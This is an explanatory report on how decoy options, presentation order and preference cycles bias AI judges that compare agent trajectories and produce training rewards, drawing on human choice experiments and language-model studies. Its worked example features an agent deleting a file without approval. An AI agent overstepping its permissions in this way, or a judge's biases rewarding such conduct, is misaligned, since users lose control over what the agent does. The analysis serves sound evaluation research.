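# Decoy, order and intransitivity effects in AI judges that compare agent trajectories

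## What does it mean for an AI judge to have a decoy effect or an order effect?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. Developers use one when a task has no automatic check and human reviewers would be too slow or too expensive. The output often comes from an agent, a language model that plans, calls tools such as a file system or a browser, reads the results and continues until it finishes or gives up. The judge receives the records of two or more such runs and picks the best one. A training procedure then turns that verdict into a reward, so anything that influences the verdict also influences what the agent learns to do.

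An AI judge's choice between two options should not depend on whether somebody adds an inferior third option (a decoy), changes the order of presentation, or presents the same options in different pairings, though all three shift people's choices. Choice theory has an exact test for each of these patterns, and the tests also work on AI judges because they need only a record of what the judge chose from each menu. Researchers have measured order effects and cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) many times on text. They have studied decoys mostly with products, job candidates and labels, and no published experiment appears to have planted a decoy among agent trajectories.

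### Trajectories, formats and rewards

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final state. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) write it as a list of steps, each containing what the agent observed, its plan, an optional safety check and an action, which is a tool call, a refusal or a final answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of trajectory comparisons whose runs last from 2 to 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. The judge needs the whole record because a run can end well after going wrong in the middle, as when an agent opens a file it should not have opened and then delivers a correct report.

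Agarwal and colleagues give the judge a short prompt. It lists the agent's tools and the user's task, shows two trajectories numbered 1 and 2, and adds a few lines of guidance: the agent should refuse harmful tasks at once, should not refuse benign ones, and should lean towards helping in borderline cases. The judge writes an analysis and then answers that the first trajectory is better, the second is better, or both are the same.

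In pointwise judging, the model scores one trajectory alone. In pairwise judging, it compares two, and in groupwise judging, it ranks three or more in a single prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026) and many other papers call groupwise judging "listwise". The menu is the set of options given to the judge at once.

Scoring items one at a time is hard because the judge has to apply the same absolute standard in every separate call. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested the same two judges in all three formats and found comparison more accurate than scoring for both. The stronger judge's scores clustered at the extremes, with 274 descriptions receiving a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the relevant pairs tied. When the same judge ranked, only 2.7% tied. Groupwise judging also seems to be more consistent across runs. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reran the reward calculation four times on eight fixed responses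 to each of 500 prompts, and the mean variance of the rewards was 0.026 with pointwise scores and 0.016 with groupwise ranks. This lower variance doesn't show that groupwise ranks are unbiased. Every rerun used the same responses, so a distortion caused by the set of responses being compared would have recurred each time.

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on judgments of which behaviour is better, instead of a hand-written reward. Developers can use pairs of items with verdicts to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred item a higher score. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this with records of a model trying out websites. The trained reward model then scores new items one at a time. Developers can also sample several rollouts of one task, each a trajectory from the agent in training, and use the judge's verdicts on them directly as rewards. Agarwal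 and colleagues add up each rollout's pairwise wins, while OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward tool for agent training, puts the whole group in one prompt and uses the judge's scores from 0 to 1. With both methods, training then strengthens the behaviour in rollouts that did better than the rest of their group and weakens the behaviour in those that did worse.

### What consistency would require

The usual yardstick for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option one score s, and the log-odds that A beats B (the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's) equal the difference between the scores:

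log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s_A − s_B

Score differences add up, so the results for two pairs determine the result for a third. If A beats B in 60% of judgments (odds of 1.5) and B beats C in 60%, then A must beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) call this the product rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and tested it on 1.8 million human votes between chatbot answers. The rule failed modestly for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. One score per option therefore did not quite account for the votes, even with human judges comparing only two answers.

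Luce's rule extends the idea to menus of any size. Each option has a positive strength v, and its share of the choices is its strength divided by the total:

P(A) = v_A / (sum of v over the menu)

With v = e^s and a menu of two, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model. The rule adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between A and B are v_A / v_B whatever else is on the menu. Bakshi and colleagues point out that votes on two answers cannot test this property, so they also gave AI judges menus of three.

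Regularity is a weaker condition than Luce's rule. It requires only that adding an option never raises another option's share. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) states it for any menu S inside a larger menu T, where the chance of choosing A from S must be at least as high as the chance of choosing it from T. Luce's rule guarantees regularity because a new option can only enlarge the denominator of each existing option's share. But a judge can satisfy regularity and still violate Luce's rule if the new option changes the odds between A and B. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of research on human choice, focuses on a looser form of independence that requires only the order of two options to stay the same, because a slight change in strength of preference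 violates the strict form, whereas a reversal is harder to dismiss.

A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Since a judge's answers can vary from call to call, the practical version uses win rates. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least half the time. The strong version requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates.

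Each effect breaks these rules in a specific way. In the table, A is the target, which an added option should help, and B is the competitor.

| Effect | Menus to compare | Pattern that reveals it | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | {A, B} and {A, B, D}; A beats D on every attribute, B does not | A's odds against B rise when D joins; in the strict form A's own share rises | Independence; in the strict form, regularity too |
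| Compromise | {A, B} and {A, B, E}; A lies between B and E on every attribute | A's odds against B rise when E joins; in the clearest case B leads the pair and A leads the trio | Independence |
| Similarity | {A, B} and {A, B, A′}; A′ closely resembles A | A's odds against B fall, because A′ takes its share mainly from A | Independence |
| Position | {A, B} with A first, then with B first | One slot wins more than half of the judgments across both orders | Order should not matter |
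| Intransitivity | {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A} | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time with both orders balanced | Transitivity |

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to tidy a code repository. Trajectory A finishes 90% of the task but deletes one file without approval. Trajectory B finishes 70% and deletes nothing. Which is better depends on how much an unapproved deletion should count against 20 percentage points of progress, and a developer may have firm views on that. Suppose the judge compares the two many times, with each shown first equally often, and picks B 60% of the time and A 40%. Strengths of 60 for B and 40 for A fit these choices.

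Suppose we add a third trajectory, D, to the prompt as a decoy. D finishes 80% of the task with two unapproved deletions. A is better on both measures, while B makes fewer deletions but also finishes less. D is a poor candidate, so we give it a strength of 5. Luce's rule then predicts that the judge will choose A 38% of the time (40/105), B 57% and D 5%. A and B are each chosen slightly less often than before, but the odds between them stay at 2 to 3.

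An attraction effect would look more like 50% for A, 46% for B and 4% for D. A would overtake B although neither run had changed, and its share would rise from 40% to 50%, which breaks regularity. A milder result of 39%, 52% and 9% would break only independence, because A's share would fall slightly while its odds against B rose from 2 to 3 to 3 to 4. The decoy in this example favours the run with the deletion, but a different decoy could favour B. For example, a rollout that finished 60% with no deletions would be worse than B but not worse than A on both counts, so an attraction effect would help B. The direction of the judge's error depends on which failures the agent happens to produce.

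In one mechanism, described by Basu Mallik and colleagues, a chooser gives each option credit for its rank on each attribute. With only A and B on the menu, A ranks first on completion and second on deletions, and B ranks the other way round, so they tie if both attributes get equal attention. Adding D, which ranks between them on completion and below both on deletions, moves B to third on completion but leaves A's ranks unchanged. In their worked example of a three-option menu, first, second and third place earn credits of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which would give A 42% of choices, B 33% and D 25%. This is a theory of human choice and not evidence about AI judges, but a judge that compares options on each criterion of a rubric could plausibly behave in much the same way.

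The compromise effect needs a different third option. Trajectory E finishes 100% of the task with four unapproved deletions. A does not dominate E, since E gets more done, but A is now the middle option, with fewer unapproved deletions than E and more of the task finished than B. With a strength of 20 for E, Luce's rule gives A 33%, B 50% and E 17%. A compromise effect might give A 39%, B 36% and E 25%. B wins when the judge compares only A and B, but A wins when E is added, which is the reversal that Rieskamp and colleagues give as the general form of the effect. Regularity still holds because A's share falls from 40% to 39%, so a researcher who checked only for rising shares would miss the reversal. Crediting ranks cannot produce it, because A is second on both attributes and B and E each have a first and a third, so all three tie. Attraction and compromise may therefore have separate causes,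 and finding one in a judge is weak evidence for the other.

To illustrate the similarity effect, suppose the third rollout is A′, a near-copy of A that also finishes 90% with one deletion. Luce's rule counts A′ as a fully separate option and gives A and A′ 29% each and B 43%. If A and A′ instead split A's old share, they get 20% each and B gets 60%, which doubles the odds of B against A. This split is arguably more sensible, since a near-copy adds no real alternative. Luce's rule is therefore a baseline for detecting menu effects, but a poor definition of good judgment.

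When a decoy resembles the option that dominates it, as D resembles A, similarity and attraction have opposite effects. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, distinguish them by the sign of the change in log-odds. A shift away from the option that the added one resembles suggests similarity, while a shift towards it suggests attraction. A result near zero could mean that the two effects cancelled each other.

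These effects may not all be bias, because a third trajectory can carry real information about the other two. If most rollouts in a group deleted files, perhaps the instructions were ambiguous. A rollout that finished everything and deleted nothing would show that A's deletion was avoidable. Rieskamp and colleagues similarly argue that people's inconsistencies often reflect "quite reasonable" dependencies on the environment. A decoy test on trajectories therefore isolates bias only if the decoy tells the judge nothing new about A or B, which takes some care to arrange. The decoy should also match the other trajectories in length and formatting, since a difference in length alone would muddle the result. Wang and colleagues control for both when they pair good trajectories with bad ones.

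### Which formats can show which effects

An order effect can occur with only two trajectories. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) formally treats a menu as a set, so reordering it should not change the choice. The swap test checks this by judging each pair in both orders, and the flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes. In one training run by Agarwal and colleagues, the judge preferred the trajectory it read first in about 60% of comparisons. Suppose that between equally good trajectories the first one wins 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Then trajectory A, which would win 40% of the time on merit, wins 50% when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. Flips are a sign of position bias when they favour one slot. Flips alone do not prove it, because a judge with no slot preference that picks A at random 40% of the time will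 disagree with itself in 48% of repeated pairs.

Cycles can also arise when a judge compares only two trajectories at a time. A judge might pick B over A because B deleted nothing, A over E because E's ten extra points don't justify three more deletions, and E over B because E finished the job and B finished only 70% of it. Each verdict is defensible on its own, but no set of scores can reproduce all three, since B would have to score above A, A above E, and E above B. A judge that tosses a coin for each pair also produces a cycle in a quarter of trios on average, so a cycle is only weak evidence about a judge's preferences unless it holds over repeated judgments.

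By definition, the attraction and compromise effects compare choices made with and without a third option in view. A judge that sees only two trajectories per prompt therefore cannot show either effect in its classical form. The same is true of the similarity effect as the table defines it. All three become possible when a judge ranks several rollouts in one prompt, and the number of trios in which they could occur grows quickly with group size. A group of eight rollouts contains 56.

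Pointwise judging scores each option without reference to the others, so the resulting choices cannot depend on context, as Pfannschmidt and colleagues note. Rajput and colleagues' measurements on text classification support this. For a small model that scored each label separately, adding one label moved the log-odds between two others by 0.01 to 0.03. For another small model that read all the labels in its prompt, the shift was 0.70 to 1.10, and 0.69 is enough to double the odds. However, these were topic and intent labels, which are very different from agent trajectories, and the two models also differed in ways other than format.

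Pairwise judging protects less against decoy effects than it seems to, because the verdicts still have to be combined. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, sum each option's wins. If A beats B 40% of the time, the expected totals are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Suppose a third option, D, is added, and the judge picks A over D 98% of the time because A clearly dominates it, but B over D only 70% of the time because that comparison involves a trade-off. The totals become 1.38 for A and 1.30 for B. A now leads, even though the preferences contain no cycle and the judge never saw all three options in one prompt. This reversal could not happen under Bradley–Terry, where the option with the higher score does better against every opponent, so it depends on a failure of the product rule. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have looked for the effect in a real training run.

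A judge that does well on pairs can still make mistakes when it ranks groups. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) studied a model that picks among listed options. In 22 to 38% of the model's errors on longer lists, the correct option had beaten every other option in pairwise comparisons. A developer who trains on groups of eight would therefore have to test the judge on groups of that size.

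## How strong are these effects in people?

In people, the attraction and compromise effects are strong when each option is described by a few numbers. Adding one option can then raise another's share of choices by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The attraction effect often disappears when people taste the options, look at them or read about them in words. Stable preference cycles are harder to find, and some researchers doubt that anyone has demonstrated them. A trajectory is mostly text with a few numbers, such as files deleted or tests passed, so the human results don't support a single prediction for an AI judge.

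### Choices between rows of numbers

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose between options in each of six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. For example, one beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 was worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second. Adding a decoy raised the share of the target, the option that was clearly better than the decoy, by an average of 9.2 percentage points, although hardly anyone chose the decoy. This violated regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one. Regularity had held in earlier experiments where stricter rules failed.

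When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without decoys, the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% the first time. Huber and colleagues attribute this smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers. A language model that judges each menu in a fresh call has no earlier answers to repeat, so the 9.2-point difference is the better comparison.

The effect also depended on where the decoy was worse than the target. Decoys that were worse only on the target's weak attribute added 13 points to the target's share. Decoys that were worse only on its strong attribute added 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and decoys that were worse on both added 8. In the file-tidying example, trajectory D is worse than A on both attributes because it finishes less and deletes more, so the nearest human figure is 8 points.

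Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested the compromise effect on 372 students. He used five calculators, ranging from one with few functions that rarely needed repair to one with many functions that broke more often, and offered three adjacent ones at a time. Students chose the calculator with 16 functions 48% of the time when it was the middle option and 26% when it was an extreme one. Across 11 such comparisons, most with other products, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

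The extreme option affected choices even when it was unavailable. Simonson described one apartment to students but told them they could not choose it. This made another apartment the compromise, and the share of students choosing that apartment rose from 50% to 66%. A rollout that a filter has disqualified might influence an AI judge in the same way if it stays in the prompt.

Simonson also fitted a model that estimates both effects in log-odds. Dominating another option added 1.17 to an option's log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 3.2, and being the compromise added 0.63, which multiplies them by about 1.9. Rajput and colleagues measured a shift of similar size, 0.70 to 1.10, in a small model given a list of labels, though the two tasks have little in common.

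### Where the attraction effect disappears

Almost all the early demonstrations described every attribute with a number. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tried other formats, sometimes with the same options. The table gives some of their results.

| Options | What people saw | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Prizes and probabilities as numbers | 14% | 28% |
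| Gambles | Probability as the shaded part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Price and picture quality as numbers | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Restaurants | Short descriptions in words | 47% | 49% |

They found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that paired the numbers with a picture or a description. They found none in 27 tests where people experienced at least one attribute directly or saw it without a number. Sometimes the decoy seemed to hurt the option it resembled. When they added half-strength grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and normal cherry, grape's share fell from 53% to 39%, just short of statistical significance. The fall in the photograph test was also not significant, and it did not recur in a much larger sample.

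The restaurant test most resembles judging trajectories, because participants had to work out from prose that one restaurant was worse than another. Frederick and colleagues also repeated an older experiment that combined ratings with verbal descriptions. They found the effect with the original materials, but not when they removed the ratings.

The attraction effect may return when people produce the numbers themselves. In one test, participants who rated each television's picture quality before choosing showed a small effect, with the target's share rising from 34% to 41%, while those who rated it afterwards showed none. A similar test with gambles found no effect, so the evidence is mixed. Still, an AI judge that scores every trajectory for progress and safety before picking a winner also turns prose into numbers, so it may be more susceptible to decoys.

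Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, say that Yang and Lynn (2014) also reported weak or inconsistent effects. Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that the effect requires people to have no strong prior preference between the two main options, to have no strong feeling about the decoy, to weigh the attributes in similar ways, and to be able to see that the decoy is dominated. This is a reasonable defence of the 1982 result, but in making it they also concede that the effect needs fairly special conditions. Trendl and colleagues (2021) later met all of these conditions in an experiment with films and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

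### Decoys that lose to both options

When Spektor and colleagues (2018, 2022) arranged three simple shapes in a triangle on the screen, the effect reversed, and the decoy helped the competitor instead of the target. Rath and colleagues suspected that the decoys in such experiments were not really decoys. Suppose people have to pick the rectangle with the largest area. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The competitor doesn't dominate the decoy on width and height, because the decoy is wider. But the decoy's area is 40 and the other two each have an area of 50, so the decoy is worse than both.

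To test this, they designed star shapes whose decoys were clearly worse than the target but hard to tell apart from the competitor. Participants chose the star that would need the least sand to fill out into a square. In the May 2025 draft of the paper, Rath and colleagues report that participants spotted the decoy more often when it appeared with the target than with the competitor. The difference was 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. The stars produced an attraction effect in a triangular layout. Rectangles in the same layout produced no overall effect, so the reversal did not replicate.

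Their explanation is that people compare options in pairs and count the wins. The target gains a point by beating the decoy, but if the competitor also clearly beats the decoy, it gains a point too and the target loses its advantage. Agarwal and colleagues' training method explicitly adds up each rollout's pairwise wins in the same way.

*A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm* describes a 2026 experiment in which Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan controlled which pairs people could compare. Twenty participants saw three blurred figures, each made of two bars, and had to find the one with the greatest total length. They could unblur two figures at a time, but on each trial the researchers disabled one of the three pairings. Afterwards, the screen showed each figure alone for long enough to equalise total viewing times.

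With the competitor–decoy pairing disabled, the target won 57.2% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. With the target–decoy pairing disabled, it won 42.0%, so the decoy helped the competitor instead. This is good evidence that the available comparisons can create or reverse the effect, though the sample was small and the reversal was an exploratory finding. The task also forced people to judge one pair at a time, so it is unclear from this result whether they would do so unprompted. If an AI judge compares trajectories in a tournament that skips some pairs to save money, the choice of pairs could similarly determine which trajectory a decoy helps.

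### Cycles between gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an experiment designed to produce cycles. Tversky used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step down in prize came with a slightly better chance of winning. Participants saw that chance only as a shaded part of a disc. He expected some people to take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because they would ignore the small difference in probability, but to take the better chance when comparing the two ends, because they would notice the large difference.

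Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the 8 who seemed likely to choose intransitively, and had them choose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Five of the eight violated the majority version of transitivity by a statistically significant margin. The first participant preferred the larger prize in 75 to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. In a second experiment, students showed a similar pattern when choosing between college applicants. When Tversky explained the rule to one of them, the student replied, "It is a reasonable way to make choices."

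Tversky also worked out when cycles are possible. If a person gives each option its own score and picks the higher, cycles cannot occur. Suppose instead that the person compares A and B attribute by attribute and chooses A when

φ₁(a₁ − b₁) + φ₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

Here a₁ and b₁ are the values of A and B on the first attribute, and φ₁ converts the gap between them into an advantage. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, choices made this way are guaranteed to be transitive only if every φ is linear, so that doubling a gap always doubles the advantage. A judge that treats small gaps as zero breaks this condition. Tversky also suggested that people are more likely to score options separately when they see one option at a time, and more likely to compare gaps when they consider one attribute at a time. By that reasoning, a rubric that compares two trajectories criterion by criterion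 is more likely to produce cycles than one that gives each trajectory an overall mark.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that results like Tversky's do not show intransitive preferences. Their example is an academic who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but starts from a different building each day. If her ranking is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her combined choices form a cycle even though her preferences are transitive on each day.

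Rankings that vary in this way still have to obey a limit:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Tversky's first participant chose $5.00 over $4.25 in 45% of trials and $4.25 over $4.00 in 85%, so the limit requires them to choose $5.00 over $4.00 in at least 30%. They did so in 15%. But with only 20 choices per pair, Regenwetter and colleagues found that chance could easily explain all of this person's departures from the limit. Only one of the eight participants broke it significantly. They then reran the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updated prizes and two additional sets of gambles, and again only one person broke the limit. Across 107 older data sets that pooled many people's choices, they found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

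This is a strong case against reading every majority cycle as irrational, but it doesn't prove that people are transitive. Someone who cycled in each direction half the time would choose each option in a pair in 50% of trials and pass the test. The dispute has continued, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people trade attributes off against each other with explanations in which they don't. The same ambiguity affects AI judges, because a judge that puts progress first in some calls and safety first in others can produce a cycle in its majority verdicts even though each call followed a consistent ranking.

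### Order and layout

Tversky randomized which side of the display each gamble appeared on, as did Regenwetter and colleagues. This stops a preference for one side from distorting the totals, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is. To get a human flip rate, a researcher would have to run a swap test on people and allow for ordinary inconsistency, as with an AI judge.

Presentation can also change the attraction effect. According to Rath and colleagues, Evans and colleagues (2021) reversed it by showing the options one at a time. Participants had to compare the option on the screen with their memory of earlier ones, and it is unclear whether the reversal came from poor memory or from missed comparisons. A person who reads several long trajectories in a row is in a similar position. A language model has the full text of every trajectory in its prompt, so it doesn't have to rely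 on memory, but it may still compare some less well than others.

Most participants in these experiments were students, picnickers or people recruited online, and their options fitted on a card or a screen. Annotators who compare chatbot answers or recordings of robots work with much longer and messier material, so neither 9 points nor zero is a safe estimate of how much a decoy would sway them. Bakshi and colleagues analysed people's votes between chatbots, which are closer to that work but involved no third option.

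### What the explanations predict for long trajectories

One explanation of the attraction effect is that the decoy changes how much a difference in an attribute seems to matter. One unapproved deletion looks serious next to a run with none, but less serious if a third run made five. An AI judge could make this error whenever trajectories contain something countable, even if the judge misses finer details. Huber and colleagues expected that more complex options would make dominance harder to see but leave this kind of effect intact, because people can see an attribute's range at a glance. Their data only partly fit this explanation, because decoys that extended the range further did not have a larger effect.

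If the effect comes from easy pairwise comparisons, the risk is greatest when two rollouts are nearly identical. They might take the same steps until one deletes an extra file, making it clearly the worse of the two. A third rollout that approached the task differently would be harder to compare with either, so the cleaner of the two similar rollouts would gain an easy win that the third might not get. Under this explanation, there should be little or no effect when every rollout takes a different route, or when the extra deletion is so deep in the log that the judge overlooks it.

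Simonson proposed that people choose the option they can best defend. He told half of his students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. A brand's share was higher when it dominated the decoy than when its rival did, and this gap was 17 percentage points wider in the group that expected evaluation. The compromise effect barely changed, although it had grown in a smaller pilot study. AI judges often have to write an analysis before their verdict, and "better than D on both counts" is an easy reason to write down. Asking the judge to reason for longer may not help, since Simonson found that people who chose the dominating or compromise option had made more elaborate and difficult decisions.

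## Do language models show attraction, compromise and similarity effects?

Adding a third option changes language models' choices, but not always in the same direction. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 mostly described products and job candidates with a few numbers. In these experiments, adding an inferior option often made models more likely to choose the option that beat it, which is an attraction effect. Two large tests from 2026 instead added look-alike labels and chatbot answers, and the added option tended to make models less likely to choose the option it resembled, which is a similarity effect. Researchers have studied the compromise effect much less.

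### Products, job candidates and web pages

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the experiment of Huber, Payne and Puto for language models. The models chose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. The researchers then added a decoy that cost more than the target, had a lower rating, or both, and tested every order of the options. Their score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, so +0.20 means a rise of 20 percentage points. They compared models before and after tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

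| Model before and after tuning | Cheaper product as target | Dearer product as target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci, then DaVinci-003 | −0.17, then +0.08 | −0.15, then −0.02 |
| T5, then Flan-T5 | −0.15, then +0.20 | +0.02, then −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B, then Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.05, then −0.03 | +0.03, then +0.24 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning creates or strengthens the bias. Four of the six scores rose clearly, but some have little to do with decoys. Untuned DaVinci picked the last option almost every time. A model that always does this chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores −0.17 whatever the products are. Flan-T5 already chose the more expensive product in nearly every two-way choice, so a decoy could hardly raise that share, and the model sometimes switched to a decoy that cost even more. GPT-4 gave the clearest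 result, scoring +0.38 for the more expensive target, about four times the average shift in Huber's students, but only +0.05 for the cheaper one.

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing post, one candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while another had six years of the first and three of the second. The prompt said the two skills were equally important. The decoy had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, so only the first candidate beat it on both. They averaged over all six orders of the candidates, using GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampling 600 answers from GPT-4.

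The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4, though the average effect was larger with GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, for which one of the two qualifications was a degree. The effect appeared for that job too when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

Valkanova and Yordanov also moved the decoy across the full grid of possible qualifications. The decoy generally helped whichever candidate dominated it and had little effect when both candidates dominated it. With GPT-4, adding an extreme candidate who had one year of experience in one skill and eight in the other helped the candidate who was now in the middle. This looks like a compromise effect, and it was weaker in GPT-3.5. When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, the target's share fell markedly.

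Irrelevant similarities also mattered. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when both had the same gender. Rollouts from one agent share many features that don't affect their quality, such as phrasing and formatting, and these might lead a judge to treat one rollout as a poor version of another.

Warning the models about the attraction effect did not reliably remove it. The researchers explained the bias in the prompt, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it, but the average effect did not change significantly in either model. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for other jobs. With only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate reduction in the effect.

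The evidence is more mixed for pages of text. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) had nine models and 540 people rate, on a five-point scale, the credibility of web pages about three COVID-19 treatments. The target was a page of misinformation with impressive details, such as the number of clinical trials. The decoy was an obviously false page on the same subtopic, and the control condition replaced it with a random page.

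The decoy often made the target look more credible when the prompt included the model's own ratings from earlier searches. GPT-4o's rating of the target rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on all three topics. The published averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku in this condition repeat figures for Llama 3 70B, apparently by mistake. Among the other seven models, the target's rating rose significantly in 12 of 21 comparisons and fell significantly in 3. In new calls without earlier ratings, it rose in 5 and fell in 6. An AI judge that receives each group of rollouts in a new call is closer to the second condition, where the decoy had no consistent effect. People showed no significant effect on any topic across all their sessions.

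Liu and He also measured ratings rather than choices. The target could be rated higher because it was contrasted with something worse. This would change a choice only if the same contrast raised the correct page's rating by less.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects. In a repulsion effect, a decoy helps the competitor. The models showed all four effects, but they matched people only qualitatively, and the decoy positions that produced each effect differed somewhat. The models also stayed sensitive to context when they wrote suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is close to what many AI judges do before giving a verdict.

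Researchers have studied choices between two products and a decoy for decades, so a model might be reproducing a famous result from its training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested attraction and compromise with new options, as part of 19 pre-registered studies. The studies compared people with their "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to over 500 questions.

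Another of the 19 studies shows why the new options are needed. Earlier research had found that reminding people about accuracy makes them better at choosing true headlines over false ones to share. When Peng and colleagues tried this with entertainment headlines, 1,003 people showed no improvement, but their digital twins improved as the earlier research predicted. A decoy effect in a model could likewise match published findings more closely than it matches how people actually choose.

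### Adding a label to a list

Rajput and colleagues made 299,463 calls to Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance. Jev classified short texts by topic or by what the writer wanted. For each text, they identified the correct label and its strongest rival, then measured the log-odds between the two with and without a third label. The results on shifts in log-odds come from 647 contested texts, where both labels had at least 5% of the probability.

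Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so two measurements will differ even if the third label does nothing. To remove this noise, Rajput and colleagues measured every menu twice and calculated

y = (shift in log-odds)² − (r₃² + r₂²) / 2

where r₃ is the difference between the two runs of the three-label menu and r₂ is the difference between the two runs of the two-label menu. Noise in both menus inflates the squared shift by the sum of their variances. The difference between two runs of one menu contains that menu's noise twice, so half its square equals the variance on average. Subtracting the two halves leaves the square of the real shift. Averaging y over all texts and taking the square root gives a typical size for the shift, though not its direction.

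In the two main data sets, adding a label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the label, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, which changes the odds by roughly a quarter.

The next table shows which way the odds moved on average. A positive number means they moved towards the correct label. The probabilities in the second column are for the banking questions, one of the two main data sets.

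| Added label | Probability it received | Shift when listed last | Shift when listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.1% | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random, from the same set | 0.1% | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to the correct label | 1.0% | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to the rival | 1.3% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 10.4% | +0.36 | +0.57 |

Adding a label similar to the rival reduced support for the rival, as a similarity effect would. Attraction would have moved the odds the other way, and the pre-registered test rejects it for this case. Under a similarity effect, a label similar to the correct answer should also have hurt the correct answer, but it made no clear difference when listed last and helped by 0.10 when listed first. Rajput and colleagues suspect that unrelated labels slightly sharpen Jev's existing preference, which may also explain some of the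 other shifts. The paraphrase result is much too large for that explanation.

The paraphrase also helps distinguish two theories of choice. Under Luce's rule, it competes as a full third option, so the correct label's average probability should fall from 66% to about 49%. In Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, a chooser discards options that lack some desired feature. This theory predicts that the correct label keeps its 66% and the two wordings of the rival split the remaining 34% equally. Jev gave the correct label an average of 64%, the original rival 24% and the paraphrase 12%. The paraphrase therefore took little probability from the correct label, but Jev did not treat the two wordings as equivalent.

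In the file-tidying example, A had 40% of the choices and B had 60%. If the agent also produced a near-copy of A, and the judge chose among all three runs as Jev did, B would keep about 58% and A would drop to about 27%, losing about a third of its share.

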